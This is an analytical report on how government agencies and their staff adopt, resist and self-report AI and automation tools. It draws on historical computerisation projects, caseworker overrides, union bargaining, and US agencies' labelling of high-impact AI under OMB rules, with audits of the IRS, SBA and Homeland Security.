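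Brookings suggests that the Trump administration, by openly linking AI to job cuts through DOGE, may have made federal staff more hesitant about tools that could otherwise free them from dull work. Pilots should be easier to study, since American agencies report them in an inventory, where a project that officials were stalling would appear as a pilot year after year. But some agencies give their entries no permanent identifier, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 of the 2025 entries with 2024 entries.

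### Agencies that would not share records

In the 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare paid for projects to connect the many local agencies that helped poor families. One common idea was a shared computer system that would record each client's needs and the services they received. Kraemer and King say this strategy failed, despite huge investment, because the agencies saw no benefit to themselves.

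*Automating a service bureaucracy* (Kling, 1977) describes a computer system for tracking referrals in "Riverville", an industrial city of 170,000 people with about 150 public and private agencies. Neighbourhood offices registered people who needed help and referred them to a suitable agency, which was supposed to return a form recording what it had done. The state welfare department, which received about a fifth of the referrals, would not take part, and neither would the county health department. Both had their own computer systems and would have gained little from another. Small charities could keep track of a few hundred clients by hand, and many had no staff to spare for the forms.

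City agencies had less choice than outside agencies. In 1972 the mayor merged all but one of them into a single division, and the system's managers then had enough backing from city hall to insist on the forms. They could not put the same pressure on outside agencies, because their only threat was to withdraw the service, which would have left the shared records even less complete. The official list of participants made the system look more popular than it was, since it counted the new division's bureaus as separate agencies. Some of the division's staff resented this.

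Some of the reports that did arrive were false. One manager found reports that appeared to show her typist had interviewed several clients. A worker at a neighbourhood office, rushing to finish a batch of forms, entered staff numbers at random. Caseworkers elsewhere still kept their own notes, because the system recorded that a counselling session had taken place but not what it was about.

Managers who depended on federal money liked the system better. Before it existed, several clerks had spent three or four days a month collating the figures that funders required. Federal auditors also trusted a computer's totals more than a hand count, although either could contain the same errors. Kling's other report on the city, *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration*, concludes that the system's main effect was to make the agencies more attractive to their funders rather than more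 efficient. Kling visited for only two days, too short a time to establish how common these practices were.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Services Integration* (1991) reviews twenty years of similar projects elsewhere and finds that the shared arrangements usually shrank or disappeared once the federal demonstration money ran out. It concludes that agencies of equal rank join such efforts "warily, if at all". Self-interest was only part of the reason. Specialists were also committed to their own methods, the people who ran the projects had poor career prospects, and after two decades nobody could say whether the results justified the cost. The agencies' refusals still hurt some clients, because the projects had made services easier to reach.

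AI tools that need records from several agencies can leave one agency paying for savings that go to another. Suppose a housing office would have to spend £50,000 cleaning its data so that a benefits agency could find £200,000 of overpayments. The government as a whole would gain £150,000, but the housing office would lose £50,000 unless the benefits agency covered the cost. A veteran of the American projects said that money coordinates agencies better than anything else.

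### Britain's Operational Strategy

A department's leaders may want a system that some of their staff oppose. By the early 1980s, Britain's Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS), a predecessor of DWP, had computerised its central offices, but about 63,000 staff in 500 local offices still worked by hand. Its first attempt to computerise the local offices, a project called CAMELOT, was supposed to cut 3,000 posts. DHSS abandoned it in 1981 after losing many programmers to better-paid private jobs, according to the National Audit Office's *Administrative Computing in Government Departments* (1984). The project and earlier experiments had cost more than £12 million.

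In 1982 DHSS proposed a far larger plan, the Operational Strategy, with about 14 major projects over 15 years. It would cost £700 million, save £1.9 billion over 20 years and let the department manage with about 20,000 fewer staff. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, gives the number of people who ran social security as 106,000, so this was a cut of nearly a fifth.

Dunleavy's model allows for an agency offering to lose a fifth of its staff, which Niskanen's original model does not predict. The department had also begun work on the idea in 1977, before Margaret Thatcher came to power promising a smaller civil service. But an agency inside the Treasury had to approve large computer projects, so the department may have promised fewer staff in the 1990s to get a bigger budget in the 1980s.

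The cost rose while the savings came slowly. Hansard (1990) gives a new cost estimate of £1.8 billion up to March 1999, with 21,000 posts to be cut. Hansard (1993) puts the cost at £2.64 billion. By April 1991 the department had counted 11,026 posts saved, just over half of what it expected by 1995–96 (Hansard, 1991).

Even that count may not mean that the workforce shrank. In Hansard (1989), a minister said that without computers the department would have needed 4,000 more staff that year, at a cost of £42 million. If officials counted the 11,026 posts in the same way, they were comparing real staff numbers with a forecast, and the department could have met its target while employing as many people as before. Managers who want to keep their staff can report such savings if the forecast is high enough.

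Outsiders could not establish whether the strategy saved money. Kelsey (1994), in *2.6bn pounds DSS computer 'failure'*, reports that independent researchers thought the department would probably achieve none of the savings it had estimated in 1989. A spokeswoman said the project had saved taxpayers more than £3 billion but could not give details. The £2.6 billion in the headline was the forecast for the whole period to 1998–99, and the department had spent £1.55 billion by spring 1993.

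The most expensive resistance came from a small group of computer operators. Managers at the Newcastle centre wanted to reorganise shifts, which could have cut some operators' earnings. They offered to protect everyone's pay until at least April 1986 (Hansard, 1984), but the unions broke off negotiations. *The DHSS shiftworkers' dispute at Newcastle Central Office* (1985) dates the dispute from 14 May 1984 to 22 January 1985. Strikers in two of the three unions had voted to return in November (Hansard, 1984), but those in the third rejected the offer.

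Hansard (1985) puts the cost at £145 million, of which £110 million went to the Post Office for emergency payments to claimants. That is almost as much as ministers later expected the whole strategy to save in a year. The operators had such power because benefit payments across the country depended on their machines. A department that moves its casework into a few central systems gives the people who run them the same kind of power.

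Willcocks and Mason (1987), in *Computerising*, trace the strike to managers who planned the technology without understanding what it would mean for staff. They argue that personnel specialists from both employers and unions should help to plan such projects. The National Audit Office found that users and senior staff had been too little involved in every project it reviewed, which supports their argument. The unions had withdrawn from an interim national agreement on new technology in 1982, but none of the four departments the auditors examined blamed the withdrawal for its problems. Leaving staff out therefore seems to have done more damage than bargaining with them.

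### When staff overrule a tool

Front-line staff can also undermine a system case by case. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed people working with predictive software in a large American police department and a criminal court. They reported in 2021 that staff in both places dragged their feet over using the predictions and obscured the data that the systems needed. Staff feared that the software would devalue their skills and help managers to watch them.

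*Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) found that new case management software threatened to turn welfare caseworkers in Ontario into data entry clerks, but they learned which entries would produce the decision they thought the law and the client's needs required. Their colleagues knew about this, but managers, auditors and clients could not see it. A caseworker can use the technique to help someone whom the software would wrongly refuse, but could also use it to turn away a client they dislike, and an appeal panel would see only a properly completed form.

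Judges can openly depart from a risk score. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges receive these scores for some people convicted of non-violent crimes. The scores influenced sentences, but the economists found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. Judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences, although young people are more likely to reoffend, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Anyone who measured only the accuracy of the software's predictions would have counted this leniency as error, because the software predicted reoffending and did not weigh blame as the judges did.

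Staff who overrule a system are sometimes correcting real mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help hotline workers decide which to investigate. A technical fault caused it to produce some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

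*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who did extra "repair work" to restore procedures and decisions that algorithms had disrupted, while short of time and resources. A manager who looked only at caseload figures might mistake this work for reluctance to use the tools. The agency got better outcomes with a simpler tool built around the caseworkers' own decisions, but it had to invest heavily in the tool's proper use.

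Advice from software does not reliably improve decisions. In a Wisconsin trial, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the assessments had not made the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Involving an official does not guarantee accuracy either. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that its staff had helped to make, it reversed nearly half of them.

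An official who overrides the software is most likely to protect the public when they have relevant information that it lacks and gain nothing personally from the change. An override that saves work, avoids blame or improves a performance figure is more likely to protect the official. For example, a child protection worker who raises every low score is less exposed to criticism if a child dies, but puts more families through investigations.

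Suppose software flags 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and staff dismiss half of the flags without a full check. If they know their claimants well, the 50 dismissed claims might include only two that are wrong. The staff would have spared 48 honest people an investigation, and 18 of the 50 claims they pursued, or 36 per cent, would be wrong. If they dismissed flags at random to keep up with their workload, they would miss about ten wrong claims, and only 20 per cent of those they pursued would be wrong, the same share as among all the claims the software flagged.

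An auditor could find out which was happening by checking a random sample of the dismissed claims, but only if staff reject the tool's advice openly. Where they have learned to alter the inputs, as in Ontario, no override is recorded. Punishing staff for overruling a tool could therefore leave an agency with fewer recorded overrides and less idea of how often its software is wrong.

### Who keeps the saved time

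Officials can welcome a tool and still prevent it from saving money. In autumn 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*.

If 20,000 people each save about 6 per cent of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes, the total equals the working time of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. But the saving is only a small part of each person's day, so managers would have to combine duties and leave vacancies unfilled to turn the slack into money.

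The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences in *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025). Users saved a little time on most tasks, and the most on writing, but took longer over scheduling and creating images. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity.

We would expect this result if staff had kept the saved time. They may also have overestimated how much they saved. According to the Department for Business and Trade, about 70 per cent of the participants were volunteers, who were probably keener on the tool than their colleagues. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a small rise in output. A department could separate these explanations by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams and comparing how many letters they and other teams answered,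 or how many cases they closed. It would also have to check the quality of the work, because a caseworker who uses the saved time to read a claim more carefully does not close more cases.

Staff can hide time saved on emails more easily than time saved by claims software, so if they are self-interested, they will probably accept writing assistants readily and resist claims software. In the survey of American public workers, far more had used generative AI at work than said their organisation had adopted AI, which fits the first half of this prediction.

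### Bargaining over software

Unions can turn their members' interests into contracts and laws. In December 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the LOADinG Act, which covers automated decisions by state agencies. The version the legislature passed required human review, regular impact assessments and public disclosure. In early 2025 an amendment replaced most of this with a public inventory of AI systems and disclosure of the tools that agencies use in employment decisions. The amendment kept the job protections, which bar agencies from using AI in ways that eliminate employees' jobs, cut their hours or pay, or weaken an existing union contract.

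Claimants therefore lost more than staff did between the two versions. Human review would have helped people whom a system wrongly refused, while the job guarantee mainly helps employees. The guarantee may still help claimants indirectly, if staff who feel secure are more willing to report a tool's faults. It also makes it harder for an agency to cut its budget when a tool saves staff time, so New York's agencies may end up with more spare capacity than those in other states.

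Other states have generally not followed New York in protecting jobs. Laws that Montana and Texas passed in 2025 regulate how public bodies may use AI, but neither includes a comparable guarantee. This is unsurprising in Texas, where most public employees have no right to bargain collectively.

Whether union resistance adds oversight or only delay depends largely on what the union asks for. The Newcastle strikers wanted to protect their shifts and pay, and claimants gained nothing from the dispute. In Michigan, the trade union sued alongside claimants to challenge false fraud findings. Bargaining for error rates, advance notice of new software or the right to overrule it without punishment gives union members some protection from blame and claimants a better chance of a correct decision. If a union bargains only for jobs, a faulty system can stay in use as long as nobody loses one.

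The federal government has created a rough test of how much unions slow adoption. In March 2025 President Trump, citing national security, signed an order that removed bargaining rights from a large part of the federal workforce, and in August the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled most of its union contracts. Federal union contracts commonly require managers to notify unions before changing how people work, so cancelling them removed one source of delay and one way to find out early that a system is bad.

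Reported AI uses at Veterans Affairs grew only slightly faster in 2025 than across the government excluding NASA, and those at the State Department, which the order also covers, grew much more slowly. If unions had been the main obstacle, agencies under the order should have adopted AI much faster. But the inventory came too soon after the union contracts were cancelled to settle the question, and the same agencies were losing staff and receiving orders to speed up. Later inventories will be more informative, particularly if they show whether projects on trial before the contracts ended went into use afterward.

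## What agencies report about their own high-risk AI

Later inventories will be informative only if agencies describe their own tools accurately. The most important judgement is whether a tool is high-risk, because the strictest safeguards apply only to tools with that label. American agencies make this judgement themselves, which is called self-classification. A self-interested agency has a reason to leave the label off, but an agency may also leave it off because it misreads vague rules or no longer has staff to read them.

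### The rules of April 2025

Under Vought's April 2025 order, an AI tool is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The order lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services, deciding who qualifies for benefits, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk of admitting foreign nationals.

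A high-impact tool needs seven safeguards. Before using it, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its benefits, costs, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it, keep a suitable degree of human oversight, let people who are negatively affected ask for human review or appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these safeguards or safely stop using the tool.

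Agencies can also avoid some or all of the required safeguards. Pilots of limited scale and length are exempt. An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. An official can decide that a tool on the list of 15 does not meet the definition of high-risk AI, and give the Chief AI Officer a written reason.

Leaving the high-risk label off a tool attracts less scrutiny than waiving a safeguard. The Chief AI Officer has to report every waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The officer has to report a decision to leave off the label only if OMB asks, and never has to renew it. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary of both the waivers and the labelling decisions. The officer oversees the labels but also has the job of promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to prefer fewer of them.

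### From "significantly influence" to "principal basis"

The Biden administration's rules of March 2024 covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. According to Brookings, they applied to tools that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the Trump administration narrowed the rules to tools that are the principal basis for outcomes. But FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* notes that both administrations' definitions used the phrase "a principal basis".

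Both accounts are accurate, because the 2024 rules used the two phrases in different places. They defined the labels by "principal basis", but presumed that a tool on their list needed safeguards if it controlled or significantly influenced a decision. Vought's order uses "principal basis" for the list as well. A tool must now meet the "principal basis" test before the presumption applies, so the presumption adds little.

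Suppose software ranks 1,000 visa applications by risk, and officers look closely only at the top 100. The ranking clearly influences which applicants face a refusal. Under the 2024 rules, the agency would have had to presume that the tool needed safeguards before it could argue otherwise. Under the 2025 rules, it can argue from the start that the officer's own reading is the principal basis for each refusal. Agencies could eventually make the same argument under the 2024 rules, so the new wording made an already avoidable label easier to avoid.

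Vought wrote that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gives the most detailed official account of when human review does remove the label in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The official must examine the underlying record and justify the decision from it, and an agency whose officials merely sign off on the software's results must apply the label. When these conditions are met, OPM thinks software that screens CVs or recommends candidates is generally not high-impact.

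It is hard to meet the conditions and still save time with the software. Suppose it sorts 500 applications and recommends 50. An official who spends ten minutes on each of the 500 needs 83 hours, about as long as it would take without the software. An official who reads only the 50 saves 75 hours, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 450, so by OPM's test the software's output was the reason for rejecting them.

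In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but said that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. Staff cuts add to the difficulty. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said they made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. If an agency does not label a tool high-risk because staff review its results, and those staff then leave, the reason for the decision no longer holds, but the rules do not require anyone to reconsider it.

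### What the label costs an agency

For an agency that cares only about its own costs, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. It labels a tool high-impact when

C < p × F

C is the cost of the safeguards, including any delay, p is the probability that somebody exposes a missing label, and F is the penalty that follows.

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a tool that ranks claims for review. Labelling the tool high-risk would require safeguards costing $400,000. Managers estimate that leaving the label off has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, and that exposure would cost $1 million, mainly from suspending the tool and answering to Congress. The expected penalty of $100,000 is less than the cost of the safeguards, so the agency leaves the label off. It would apply the label if the chance of exposure rose above 40 per cent or the safeguards cost less than $100,000.

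Safeguards can also recover part of their cost. If testing the tool would save the agency $350,000 in appeals over mistakes, the net cost falls to $50,000 and the high-risk label becomes worthwhile. The agency saves this money only if it bears the cost of its mistakes. Where wrongly accused claimants pay without appealing, as many did in Michigan and Australia, the agency saves little by finding its errors.

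The penalty in the formula appears to be small. Vought's order sets no fine and gives the public no rights to enforce it. OMB can ask for an agency's documents, and an agency that has not complied is supposed to stop using the tool, but the order specifies no consequence if the agency keeps using it.

An individual official's incentives may differ from the agency's. If another team has to do the testing, but the official who signs the form takes the blame for a scandal, that official has good reason to apply the high-impact label. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says agencies interpret the high-impact standard too cautiously for hiring software. Pahlka's account of defensive managers would predict this, and it is evidence against the idea that agencies always under-report. But OPM was trying to speed up adoption, so it had its own reason to see agencies as too cautious.

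### Fewer labels and many blanks

In 2024 agencies flagged 351 AI uses, 16.5 per cent of the total, as affecting rights or safety. In 2025 they labelled 445, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. At the 2024 rate, they would have labelled nearly 600.

NASA accounts for about a third of the fall in the share. It listed 425 uses in 2025, most of them newly reported, and labelled only one as high-impact. If we leave NASA out of both years, the share falls from roughly 16.6 per cent to 13.9 per cent. The Department of Commerce left the category out of its inventory, which also lowers the count.

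Brookings tracked some tools from 2024 to 2025 by matching agencies and names. Of those flagged as high-risk in 2024, 175 kept a label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Only eight tools gained a label. Self-interest could explain why more tools lost a label than gained one, but so could officials honestly applying a narrower rule.

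The Department of Health and Human Services has gone furthest, labelling only two of nearly 450 uses high-risk. Neither was in operation, and neither was among the four it had flagged the year before. One of those four, a tool for sorting reports about the safety of migrant children who had left the department's care, was to recommend which reports staff should read first. In a very similar entry for 2025, the department mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If it really dropped the ranking, the tool became less risky. If it only changed the description, the tool is as risky as before but no longer labelled high-risk.

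The department also plans to use generative AI for the first round of scoring nursing scholarship essays, but did not list this even as presumed high-impact. The WISeR pilot is not one of its two labelled uses either, although Vought's list covers AI that helps to allocate care under public insurance. The pilot began just as agencies were publishing their inventories, so it may be missing from the 2025 inventory because of timing.

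Homeland Security relied heavily on its power to overrule the presumption that a use is high-impact. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The 46 include ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department said ELITE was not high-impact because it outputs only standardised addresses. Although an address does not determine whether someone is deportable, it can affect whose home officers visit.

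Even the tools that agencies labelled high-impact often lacked safeguards. In the 2025 inventory, over 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation were missing some of the required information. Most agencies published that inventory a few months before the compliance deadline, so the figure shows how unprepared they were rather than how many broke the rule. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Immigration officers had used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by face or fingerprint, since May 2025 without an appeal process or a completed impact assessment.

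### The deadline of April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies after the deadline what they had done and compared their old and new inventories.

| Agency | What it filed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
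| Energy | Removed the label from both of its high-impact uses in operation |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its remaining tool in operation did not meet every requirement |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two uses |
| NASA | Kept one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
| Labor | Labelled one use, having given no risk levels before |
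| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The Energy Department's change was probably right, although it looks suspicious. The two tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The department also waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, even though it did not consider the tool high-impact and so did not need a waiver. An agency trying to evade the rules would be unlikely to do that.

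Veterans Affairs shows that a large agency could meet the deadline, at least on paper. But a spreadsheet entry is much weaker evidence than a test result, and nobody outside the department has published a check of the 90. The four tools it withdrew may have been unsafe, in which case the rule worked as intended, or the department may have put off work that it intends to do later.

Homeland Security filed its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguard entries but had removed others. Customs and Border Protection took the high-risk label off a tool that checks travellers' identities, gave no reason and erased the safeguards it had already described. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate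 reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although officers had been using it since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

Some changes went the other way. The department applied the label to a screening tool used by the Transportation Security Administration. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The duty to comply or stop may have led ICE to retire the score, but the agency did not explain its decision. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that, even after the July filing, the department and ICE still fell short of even the administration's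 minimal standards.

### The audit of the Internal Revenue Service

An agency can label an AI tool high-risk only if it knows it has the tool. GAO spent two years examining AI at the IRS and published its findings in March 2026.

The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 active ones in June 2025, of which 77 were still in development. Part of this growth came from listing older uses late. At least 43 uses added to the internal list from 2023 onwards had begun before August 2022, so the first list probably covered about a fifth of the agency's AI uses at the time.

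The IRS left 65 of the 126 uses off the public list, marking them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, which the rules allow. ICE's public inventory was also incomplete in May 2024. It listed 23 AI tools when the agency was running about 42, according to records released in litigation and described by Lawfare.

Other tools were missing even from the internal list, so the IRS could not have applied safeguards to them systematically. ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI, including biometric identification, but the officials responsible for its contract said they had not known this. The unit that investigates tax crimes had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases. Its officials said the earlier rules on commercial products were unclear and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.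 GAO pointed out that they could have listed the tools in general terms and kept the details elsewhere.

Contractors are involved in about four-fifths of the IRS's AI uses, yet by May 2025 its procurement staff had not searched existing contracts for AI. The agency already had contract software with an AI search function that could have helped, and had listed that software in its own inventory.

GAO also found at least one problem in 62 of the entries. Over a quarter of all entries did not state the expected benefit. One tool was built to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to select returns for ordinary audits. It was listed as a single use, and the IRS disagreed that these were separate uses. Listing them separately matters because a tool that is harmless in research can be high-impact when used to decide who gets audited.

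The job cuts of 2025 explain much of this. Between January and May, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time, about 10 per cent of its staff. The team that oversees AI and maintains the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff. It suspended its quality reviews and began accepting entries with little more than a name and a contact, because it preferred an incomplete entry to none. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. In February 2026 it clarified that its rules cover tools run by contractors and brought back expert reviews of high-impact uses, but it was still under a hiring freeze.

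### The Small Business Administration's missing lists

SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. According to Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, officials told GAO that this was partly because they believed they had no AI to report. They also cited missing documents and staff turnover, but could not fully explain the gap. SBA had in fact used at least one AI system since 2021, a machine learning tool for preventing fraud in pandemic loans. Disorganisation is a more likely cause than concealment, because SBA had no obvious reason to hide a tool that would have made it look vigilant.

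Its newer fraud project is harder to excuse. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud prevention pilot, and said in July that it was expanding the work. The inventory it published in March, a year after pausing its earlier AI projects, omits a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, considered that pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent and fraud detection is on Vought's list. As a pilot, the tool might have been exempt from the safeguards, but SBA still had to report it.

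### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Other governments also depend on agencies to report honestly, but ask them different questions. The British test for whether a tool needs a published record includes significant influence on decisions, which is closer to the American wording of 2024. A record triggers no further safeguards, so agencies have less reason to avoid filing one than to avoid applying the American label. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records, and recent counts are about four times as high. Departments responded to pressure, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many tools should have a record.

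In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5 per cent of them, about 22, in the Dutch algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. These figures are two years old and include experiments, which have less need to be registered. But agencies were still not keeping complete lists less than four years after a Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal.

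Canada leaves less to officials' judgment. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support administrative decisions. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. A system that scores above 50 per cent of the maximum reaches level three, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has strong enough measures to reduce the risks, the score falls by 15 per cent of its value.

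A system that scores 55 per cent would therefore drop to about 47 per cent, and to level two. A department close to a boundary has a reason to answer generously about its precautions, but it must publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute particular answers. Departments have published a few dozen assessments, while the federal register lists 409 systems. Many of the 409 do internal work that needs no assessment, so the gap greatly overstates non-compliance.

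### Self-interest, confusion or too few staff

If agencies were merely confused, their mistakes should go in both directions and affect trivial tools as often as sensitive ones. Some mistakes fit this explanation, including Energy's unnecessary waiver and the over-cautious hiring offices OPM described. An earlier GAO audit also found that one of two cybersecurity tools on Homeland Security's list was not AI. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) likewise concludes that agencies apply the label inconsistently.

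Shutdowns explain some of the lateness. The government closed for 43 days in autumn 2025, and Homeland Security had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days when the April deadline passed. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdowns as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. They had also been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. Nor can the shutdowns explain why Homeland Security deleted safeguards that its staff had already described.

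Lack of staff best explains the IRS's incomplete entries and SBA's missing years. It explains the risk labels less well, because an agency with too few people to run the safeguards could leave the entries blank, as many did, without declaring the tool low-risk. Self-interest fits best where agencies removed or refused the high-risk label for enforcement tools they wanted to keep using, as with Customs and Border Protection's identity tool and SBA's fraud pilot. Even there, the evidence is limited to the pattern of decisions and the thin reasons given for them. No published document shows an official choosing a label to avoid the work the safeguards require.

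Veterans Affairs labelled 59 per cent of its AI uses as high-impact, while Health and Human Services labelled fewer than 1 per cent. Some of this difference arises because Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals and Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and researches. The formula suggests that the added cost of testing and the chance of being found out also matter. A hospital has to test a tool that reads breast scans whatever OMB requires, so the label adds little to its costs. An office that sorts reports about migrant children would have to start testing from nothing, and the children would be unlikely to find out if it did no testing.

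## Whether outside overseers keep pace

An agency that leaves the high-risk label off a tool is counting on nobody outside noticing. Whether anyone does depends on the oversight capacity of the auditors, regulators, courts and legislators who watch the agency, meaning their staff, skill, information and legal power to examine, correct or stop a system. American agencies reported 69 per cent more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, so their overseers had to expand or work faster just to check the same share of uses.

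Three measures would show whether overseers are keeping pace: the number of systems in use per examiner qualified to test them, how long a system runs before its first outside audit, and the share of audit findings that lead an agency to change a system.

A government with 50 qualified examiners, working in pairs and taking six months per system, could check 50 systems a year. American agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, so checking each of them once at that rate would take nearly nine years. If the number of systems rose by a quarter and five examiners left, checking them all would take more than twelve years. Suppliers update some models every few months, so a system that passed in the first year could be quite different by the last. The actual ratio of examiners to systems is hard to calculate because overseers generally publish their total staff, not the number who can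 test a model.

GAO reported that by July 2025 agencies had carried out only four (11 per cent) of the 35 AI recommendations it made in December 2023. The examples it gives are administrative steps that did not change any AI tool. The Office of Personnel Management listed job rotation programmes that could spread AI expertise, and the Department of Transportation sent OMB a plan.

Agencies usually act on GAO's recommendations eventually. GAO's acting head, Brown (2026), reports in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that agencies have carried out about 84 per cent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. They had up to 15 years to do so, compared with 19 months for the AI recommendations, some of which may have become irrelevant when OMB replaced its AI guidance in April 2025.

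### Two years to audit one agency

GAO worked on its audit of AI at the Internal Revenue Service from April 2024 to March 2026, after two Democratic members of the House asked for it. The list of tools it examined dates from June 2025, nine months before GAO published the audit.

The IRS began 84 of the 126 AI uses on the list between June 2022 and June 2025, and GAO's report followed nine to 45 months later, in March 2026. Two other uses date back to 2008, about 18 years before the report. GAO had already reviewed several of the agency's AI applications separately before 2026. At that three-year rate of 28 new uses a year, about 20 more would have started between the list and the report, although job cuts probably slowed the agency down.

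Auditors also have trouble choosing a tool to audit if the agency has not listed it. In November 2022 the IRS began work on software that looks for employees who might threaten its systems, but it did not list the software until June 2025, 31 months later. The auditors' report came nine months after that, so faster auditing could have shortened only the last nine of the 40 months.

These figures overstate the delay in one respect, because they count from the day work began, and 77 of the 126 uses were still in development. They also understate it, because GAO checked the agency's records and management but did not test whether each model gave correct answers. Many of the 49 tools in operation may not yet have had an outside test.

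### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" in 1984 to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect oversight. Routine audits are police patrols, while fire alarms rely on the people affected to report problems, using rights to see records, comment on a plan or sue.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over inspecting agencies themselves ("police patrols"). Citizens and interest groups look for problems at their own expense, and legislators take the credit for fixing them. Complaints may also reveal more problems, because inspections cover only a sample of what an agency does.

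Oversight that relies on complaints works only if the people affected know what happened to them. When a model picks a claimant for a fraud check, the claimant knows only that the payment is late. With DWP's advances model, even the caseworker does not know that a model made the referral.

Suppose a model wrongly delays payments to 1,000 people, and one in 20 of those who know about the model complains. If all 1,000 know, an ombudsman receives 50 complaints about the same system and has good reason to investigate. If only one in 50 knows, the ombudsman receives one complaint, which looks like an isolated mistake.

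Even a claimant who knows about the software cannot tell from a single refusal whether it refuses people of their nationality more often than others. Researchers needed data on many taxpayers to show that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others. Finding such a pattern requires patrol-style oversight or an agency that publishes its results for each group.

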